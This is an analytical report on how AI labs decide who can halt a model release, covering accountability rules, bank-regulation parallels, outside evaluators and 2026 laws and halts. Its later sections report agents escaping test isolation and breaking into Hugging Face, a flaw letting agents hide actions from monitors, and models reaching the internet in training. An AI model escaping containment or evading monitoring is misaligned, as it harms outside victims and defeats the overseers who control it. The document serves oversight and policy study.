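An audit mostly shows afterwards whether the company followed its process. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who could have stopped the release at the time. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or limit its effects while doing so can still change the outcome. These people and institutions must also be accountable if they fail to use that capacity when they should have. By this definition, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have control, because control requires more than the ability to warn, audit or recommend.

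The definition separates technical control from institutional control. A switch that reliably turns the model off is an example of technical control. Institutional control depends on whether a particular person has the knowledge, authority and time to use the switch, and the independence to use it when her colleagues would rather she didn't.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to say publicly who can stop a model and who answers for approving it. They would reject any reply that lacks one of four things:

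- a named person with defined authority;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of an independent observer, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's would meet the four requirements, because both assign powers to posts rather than named people and neither supplies the required numbers. The main advantage of the requirements is that they are hard to satisfy with vague language. They also impose little burden, since a laboratory could publish all four items without revealing anything about its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat a high number of stops as a good result, because it could reflect either a vigilant officer or careless engineers. They think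 the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. This work gives them practical knowledge and also a reason to think companies need more records.

### A decision record for an invented release

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record that must show whether the decision owner accepted, overrode or ignored a challenge. The person who makes the challenge must not depend on the release for pay or promotion. A public summary would name the decision owner but not the challenger, so that junior staff can object safely.

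In the invented example below, a company wants to sell a model called Heron to 40 business customers, with a web browser attached.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | Priya Nair, cyber evaluations. Between 2 and 13 February her team gave Heron 120 tasks that involved breaking into networks. It completed 31, and the threshold is 36. The browser was not ready, so she tested Heron without it. |
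| Who challenged the decision, and how | Tom Adeyemi, risk team, on 3 March. A browser might take Heron over the threshold, so he asks for a repeat of the tests before any customer gets one. The board's risk committee sets his pay. |
| Who decided | Helen Marsh, head of products, on 5 March. She accepts the challenge and releases Heron to the 40 customers without the browser. |
| Whether anyone could still stop or undo it | Yes. The company keeps the weights on its own servers. The engineer on call may switch off any tool or account, and Marsh or the chief risk officer may withdraw the model. Engineers practised a withdrawal on 26 February while an internal auditor watched. It took 11 minutes. |
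| What happened afterwards | On 20 March Heron completed 44 tasks with the browser. The company withheld the browser until 2 May, when the evaluators had tested a new filter. By 30 June it had confirmed no break-ins. |

The dates matter as much as the names. If Adeyemi had written his challenge on 6 March, the record would still show that the company had a critic, but Marsh would already have decided. If she had overridden him on 5 March, her name and reasons would have been on record before anyone knew how the release would turn out. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any later review to judge her on whether she disclosed the evidence and answered the warning, whatever the outcome.

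A reader could not tell from the record whether Nair's team had tried hard enough. A score of 31 might mean that Heron is fairly weak, or that a better test would have produced a 50.

Many decisions inside a laboratory become standing instructions to AI agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. Otherwise an agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

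### The British Senior Managers Regime

British law has made named individuals responsible for the important jobs in banking since 2016. After the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in its 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime, which has covered most other financial firms since December 2019.

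A bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints a senior manager. These posts include the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit, so the regime covers all three lines. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she personally answers for. The bank must also keep a map of how its managers' responsibilities fit together, which helps regulators find risks that no manager is responsible for.

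Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended, the regulators can act against a senior manager if the bank broke a rule in her area and she did not take the steps that somebody in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulators must prove that she did not take those steps. Parliament first planned to make the manager prove that she had acted reasonably, but dropped the plan before it took effect. The FCA has said it considers what a competent manager would have done at the time, without hindsight.

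Under the FCA's handbook, a bank must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that a new senior manager has the information she needs before she starts, including details of unresolved breaches and of concerns the regulators have raised. The FCA expects this handover material to include opinions and priorities as well as facts. A note telling her which policies staff ignore is much more useful than one that only lists the policies.

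If a senior manager at a British bank is away temporarily or leaves unexpectedly, somebody without approval can cover for up to 12 weeks. In July 2025 the regulators proposed to relax this, so that the bank would only have to apply for approval within the 12 weeks. Silicon Valley Bank in California, which failed in March 2023, had spent about eight months of the previous year without a chief risk officer. The vacancy was probably not the main cause of the failure, but a British bank would have needed an approved replacement, or an application for one under the proposed change, well before the eight months were up. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to state in writing who took over each of Dylan Scandinaro's duties when he stopped being Head of Preparedness.

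One case under the regime closely resembles a release decision. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank adequately checked its supplier's assurance that it was ready. An executive at a laboratory who accepts a summary of the test results is in much the same position. But the fine came five years after the failure, which is longer than most frontier laboratories have had a safety framework.

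### Whether the regime changed conduct

The FCA's 2019 stocktake of the regime in banks found that senior managers were clear about their own accountability, but that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. In 2020, the PRA reported that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

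That 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the firms were answering their own supervisor, and few would want to tell it that its main reform had made no difference. Neither evaluation compared banks under the regime with similar banks outside it. The regulators have fined few senior managers for breaches of the regime, which might mean that people behave better or that such cases are hard to prove. The evaluations are fairly good evidence that the regime made clear who was responsible for what, but much weaker evidence that it led to fewer bad decisions.

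### Chief risk officers and bank losses

Research on banks offers a harder test, because investigators can count the losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the strength of risk management at 72 listed American banking groups. The score reflected factors such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less risk of extreme falls in their share price, and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also tended to have less risk of such falls the following year.

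Reporting lines seem to matter too. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that American banks did significantly better in 2007–08 if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. They measured performance by share returns and return on equity, so their result is about shareholders' losses and only indirectly about anyone else's.

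*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied 157 large American banks and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to increase their use of new and risky derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset or event. The paper offers two explanations. Many of the new officers saw their job as getting the best return for a given risk, and encouraged the trades. Other managers may also have felt less need for caution once someone else was formally in charge of risk.

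The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because the third measured whether a bank appointed a risk officer and the first measured how much power the officer had. To get the benefit, a laboratory would therefore have to give its officer real power, for instance through pay close to that of the head of research and the right to report directly to the board. None of the studies is an experiment, though. A cautious board may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid bad loans, in which case the board's caution would explain the better results. The findings also may not apply to laboratories, because a bank makes thousands of loans and can count its losses, whereas a laboratory makes a few large releases and hopes the worst outcome never happens.

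### Objections to the named officer

Some fear that the officer would mainly be there to take the blame. TSB is an awkward case for supporters, since Abarca was the only executive the regulators fined, although the board had also backed the move to the new system. A laboratory can reduce this danger, but not remove it, by recording both the executive who approved the release and the officer who reviewed it, and by judging both on what they knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that heavy personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A frightened risk officer might keep asking for more reports, and her colleagues would soon learn to bypass her.

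The officer may also lack technical knowledge, which I think is the best argument for integration. A risk manager from a bank would ask which version the evaluators tested, but she might not see why penalising a model for its written reasoning can spoil the evidence from later tests. Schuett expects laboratories to train either AI specialists in risk management or risk managers in AI, and neither will be quick. The officer's team could include researchers who work beside the developers but whose pay she sets. She also needs the right to withhold approval until someone has explained the evidence in a way she understands. This would sometimes delay a good model because of a poor explanation.

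A chief executive can also overrule the officer or replace her. At MF Global, an American brokerage, chief risk officer Michael Roseman objected to the firm's growing bets on European government debt. He left in early 2011, his successor had less authority, and the firm went bankrupt that October. Roseman already had a title, but it might have helped him more if only the board could dismiss him and had to explain publicly why it did. British banks must tell regulators when a senior manager leaves and why. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose recording the name of anyone who overrides a warning. A chief executive could still overrule an adviser, sometimes with good reason, but the decision would be on record.

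The last objection is that a separate function slows the work without making it safer. Schuett accepts that extra layers of oversight reduce efficiency, and the derivatives study suggests they can even make other people less careful. A laboratory could limit the delay by requiring formal approval only for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and by letting the risk team see the model during training. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have it publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review agreed in advance. If building takes four months and checking takes five, the laboratory will soon be training new models before it has settled the questions about the old ones. Delay is useful in that case, because without it the laboratory would release models that nobody has finished checking.

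An officer whose challenges changed no decision in two years would be harder to defend. The board could find out why no decision changed by reading her challenges alongside the decision owners' replies, provided both sides wrote them down before each launch.

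## The case for giving outsiders part of the decision

A laboratory can reassign, overrule or dismiss anyone it appoints, so supporters of outside involvement argue that safety cannot depend on one trusted insider. Good pay and direct access to the board make a safety officer harder to ignore, but she still works for the company whose release she may want to block.

The people who might be hurt also have no say. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test when OpenAI's agents attacked it. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that the public can trust a company with a rival close behind it to weigh the risks as the public would, even though every leading company says it wants to build AI properly. Even an honest officer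 may approve a model that most people would want held back, because she believes that a careless competitor will win if her company waits.

Outsiders' share in the decision can range from seeing the evidence, to publishing what they find, to having the power to stop a release. The arrangements that laboratories made in 2026 let outsiders see some of the evidence and publish some of their findings, but no one has announced an arrangement that lets them stop a release.

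### The board that dismissed a chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* reproduces the announcement, which made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors had the legal authority to remove him because they ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors.

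The directors lost anyway. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares at a high price within weeks. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports Toner's claim that a company lawyer tried to intimidate her during the crisis. The lawyer had warned that the directors might be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart. Altman returned after about five days, and Toner lost her seat.

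Supporters of outside control conclude that formal power over a chief executive is of little use if employees can all quit in response to its use. A court or regulator does not need OpenAI's employees to stay, so the employees' threat to quit would have influenced it much less.

The directors also lacked information. Toner said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The next board rejected such accusations (The Decoder, *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*). A law firm's review found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, objected that OpenAI had not shared the firm's report inside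 or outside the company (The Decoder).

The crisis is weaker evidence about release decisions than people often assume. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the review that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, so nobody knows whether the staff would have rebelled against a board that was holding back a dangerous model. The directors also gave employees almost no explanation, which made it easy to side with Altman. An outside body that wanted to stop a model's release would need its own access to the evidence and would need to be able to explain its reasons publicly on the first day.

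### What the law requires

Governments have mostly asked laboratories to describe how they make decisions. The European Union goes furthest in specifying who must do what. Commitment 8 of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to divide responsibility for the most severe risks. A board committee or another independent body oversees the risks, and executives such as the head of research or the head of product are responsible for managing them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company assesses and reduces the risks, and cannot also be in charge of research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit must assure the overseers that these arrangements work.

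Mia Glaese could hardly be the monitoring executive, because she is OpenAI's vice-president of both research and safety. OpenAI may well have given the job to someone else, but the public cannot easily check, because a company sends its full framework to the Commission's AI Office and may publish only a summary.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but the AI Act it is based on is binding. The Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and fine it for refusing. This is the clearest legal power any outsider has over a release, although the Commission would normally use it after the model had reached the market.

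California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also describe their internal governance, but a company could meet this requirement by writing that "senior leadership" approves releases. The law does not require an independent audit, but developers must state how far outside evaluators were involved.

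SB 53 is stronger on protecting staff. Transparency International U.S. (2025) points out that it covers employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even when the company has broken no law, which matters because the most dangerous practices may not be illegal yet. But it protects only employees whose work concerns these risks, and only if they take their warning to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with the power to act on it, rather than to an outside researcher.

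New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, resembles California's SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office for this work within the department that supervises the state's banks. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the three laws as part of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks.

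| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Particular executives must hold particular jobs, but the public may not learn who they are | No | No |
| Described process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit | Internal assurance, plus outside evaluation of models with some exceptions | No | No |
| Staff who report | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | Own protection for staff who work on these risks | No protection of its own; the state's general employment law applies |
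| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million. A $1 million penalty will not change the launch date of a product that brings in more than that every hour, so the state laws depend mainly on embarrassment and on what employees are willing to report.

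No federal statute had displaced the state laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to displace them: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to a minimum standard that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,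 2026), which probably helps her version.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The laboratories have moved faster than Congress to bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with close to the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Amodei welcomed the accord but has since argued that the public could be in danger if even one company broke such promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

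Anthropic announced the most generous arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that evaluators must also be independent of the company, for example by holding none of its shares and taking no funding from it.

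Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is alone in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it needs the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power, because a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to stop, while the announced terms do not allow METR to delay a release. METR's influence comes from what it can publish and from people inside Anthropic knowing that it might publish.

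OpenAI began with a smaller experiment, in which METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, the two researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Their findings included a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

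Readers of the public summary therefore have to trust OpenAI's account of both what it removed and what it repaired. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future.

The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November go further in some respects. Apollo Research is allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, but will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's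 staff use. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi is glad the four groups are there, but thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of the company's daily discussion takes place, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This gap seems the most serious for release decisions, because an evaluator can study a training run in detail without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group advised against the launch. But Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment for early 2027 that would cover how test results inform releases.

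An AI laboratory may release a model despite a clear warning from testers. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If her account is right, the testers did their job but had no say in the release decision.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will tell them where to look. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang may have made such employees more cautious, whether or not it was justified.

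The dispute began with a leak on 1 September 2026, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique which made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started an investigation, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of passing secrets about its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some of the three researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

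OpenAI says that they violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was on the team OpenAI assigned to work with METR, and he calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason for her dismissal, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She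 says she had asked the company to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks the reasons look like pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings took place at the same time. Those are fair grounds for suspicion, but not proof. A company that had lost a valuable secret would also investigate everyone in contact with the suspected recipient. The disappearing messages removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or supported the company.

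The more lasting problem is that OpenAI's managers decide which conversations with an evaluator are proper, even though part of the evaluator's job is to assess those managers. During the Hugging Face inquiry, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, and Korbak feared that METR would see too little. Both concerns were reasonable, but the company settled the matter itself. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and he wants written rules on how staff may deal with auditors. SB 53 would probably not have helped him, because it does not protect conversations with an outside researcher.

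### Who could stop a model under Anthropic's draft bill

Supporters of outside control disagree about who should be able to order a halt. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, and many of the company's usual supporters were angry.

The draft would require large developers to have safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and submit to independent evaluators. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could halt a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened to kill or severely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. An evaluator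 who found such a danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could act independently.

Wiblin adds that, under the text, the commerce secretary would have to approve the case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give no special weight to the department's view. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He doubts that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent.

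The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It listed the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but an apparent drafting error left this clause without legal effect. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, which gathers reactions to the text, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that the bill would protect the public less than existing law does, because state courts can already order a defendant to stop something dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also thinks the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent. The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June. The company then opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposed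 framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, though weaker on emergency shutdowns. He also gave a good reason for that weakness: a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a broad power to close it down. Anthropic has grounds for this fear, since the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

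Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics on 18 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces much of his reply with Zvi's rebuttals. Cimino wrote that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. The damage threshold came from California law. The draft also let a court halt a model's internal use, which even Zvi considers a big improvement. Cimino promised to revise the language on state law, reconsider the thresholds, and find ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators.

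Zvi objects that the Hugging Face attack would not have reached the threshold, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. That objection is right about a halt but less clearly so about reporting. Cimino says the draft requires a company to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which describes the attack well.

Preventing abuse does not really explain why only one official could go to court. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same judge. This would stop a negligent president from blocking the power's use by doing nothing, without making it easier for a hostile president to misuse than under Anthropic's draft. Some critics wanted a narrower bill. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned that the bill's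 lower threshold for counting as a frontier system could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

On 30 November Amodei published a proposal that moved closer to the critics' position. InfoCom reports that federal law would set minimum requirements and let states go further. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the rules would cover training and internal use as well as release. A model's training or deployment could be blocked if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. He would also have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which suggests how long a company thinks it can wait when its rivals do not have to.

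### Objections to outside control

Laboratories worry that evaluators will pass secrets to a rival. OpenAI's pilot showed that some precautions are easy to take, such as supervising visits and keeping devices on the premises. Bank examiners also see information that is very valuable to competitors, and in the United States they commit a federal crime if they disclose it without permission. An evaluator from a non-profit risks mainly a contract and a reputation, so a similar law for evaluators might make companies more willing to share confidential information.

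Outside review is harder when evaluators need to see the secret itself, as with the architectures that Anthropic keeps from METR. METR can still measure how much of a finished model's reasoning is written down, but by then the company has spent months training it. As a compromise, a company could show new architectures to two or three evaluators who agree not to work for a competitor for some years.

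Outsiders also know less than the staff and have less time. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He argues that they will spend most of their effort keeping up with internal documents and will miss whatever they don't have time to read. He is probably right that six people can't certify a whole company, so a clean report from such a small team should offer little reassurance. But they may still find serious faults, and a report of those is worth having. In OpenAI's pilot, two researchers working for three weeks found a gap in the monitoring that the company's much larger staff had not closed.

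At present the laboratories choose their own evaluators, set the scope of the evaluation and can decline to renew the arrangement. Bullock expects evaluators without a government licence to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Licensing sets a minimum standard, but the company would still choose among the licensed firms. A regulator could remove that choice by assigning the auditors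 itself and charging the companies for them.

The last worry is that sharing the decision would leave nobody accountable for it. If an evaluator approves a model that later causes harm, the executive will blame the evaluator, and the evaluator will blame the company for withholding documents. Lawmakers can limit this by keeping the company liable. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), holding that federal approval of a drug's label did not protect its maker from a patient's lawsuit. Under Amodei's November proposal, companies would likewise remain liable for harm even if they had met all the new requirements.

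Letting outsiders refuse a release without asking them to approve one would also help. In the invented case of Heron, an outside evaluator with that power could have kept the browser from customers in March, even if Helen Marsh had wanted to include it. Marsh would still have had to put her name to whatever the company released.

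## Who stopped or delayed models in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that they had stopped, delayed or restricted a model, or work on one, for safety reasons. These decisions test the three views on responsibility better than any published rule does, because somebody had to make each decision and it lost the company time or sales. Most concern either reinforcement learning or Astra, the family of OpenAI's most capable models.

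OpenAI's executives explained some of the decisions publicly, but its announcements do not name anyone who made the decisions or approved a restart. The table therefore lists who spoke publicly about each decision, since the public record has nothing closer to identifying who made it.

| Case | Trigger | Who spoke for it | What stopped, and for how long | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 19 July: cyber tests and research use | A security alert about unusual use of credentials | The company | The tests in progress, then research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet; OpenAI restored this in stages | Who ordered the stop; who cleared each stage |
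| OpenAI, 7 August: work on GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests and expert assessments of its cyber abilities | The company | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules; much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Who decided; what share of the work stopped; who approved each restart |
| OpenAI, August: training | The July attack and the Astra results | Sam Altman | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | The exact dates of the two weeks; who approved the restarts |
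| OpenAI, 3 September: limited release of GPT-6 Astra | Its "Critical" cyber rating | Greg Brockman | Access to the full cyber abilities, except for a small group of testers | What the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended; whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) voted |
| OpenAI, 20 September: training and internal use | A model in training reached the internet | The company | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Who decided; who approved the restart |
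| OpenAI, 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Saachi Jain | The planned October release, permanently | Who decided; whether staff still use the model |
| Anthropic, 31 August (date of announcement) | Probably break-ins by its own models during tests | The company | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Apparently, who ordered the halt and who ended it |
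| Meta, September (date of announcement) | Safety and security concerns | Mark Zuckerberg | The launch of a Muse model | Apparently, who raised the concerns and who decided |

### Who should have noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, a group of OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, worked together without permission, and broke into systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden messages and internet access. On 5 July, after a shared software service had failed, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the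 forbidden messages or how much they mattered.

The intrusion at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI's staff knew that their agents were involved. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

Rosenbacke and colleagues relay a slightly different account from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, in which engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The difference affects the remedy. Engineers who can't interpret what they see need training or a specialist to ask. But if one team has part of the evidence and another has the power to act, the company needs a rule about who must tell whom. OpenAI admits that it was weak at passing early warnings upwards, so poor communication was at least part of the cause.

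The incident does not strongly support any of the three views. People close to the work saw the first signs, as supporters of integration would expect, but the tests continued. The security team, which is nearer to a separate function, stepped in but treated the problem as a fault in one service. Outsiders noticed only when they became the victims. A risk owner for escapes from test environments would have been the obvious person for both teams to tell, and OpenAI has not said whether it had one.

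OpenAI also had a tool that might have prevented the attack. It already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so somebody had to choose where to use it. They left out tests in which models with reduced safeguards were trying to break into software. Two employees had warned top executives by email about this kind of gap, Frenkel and colleagues reported.

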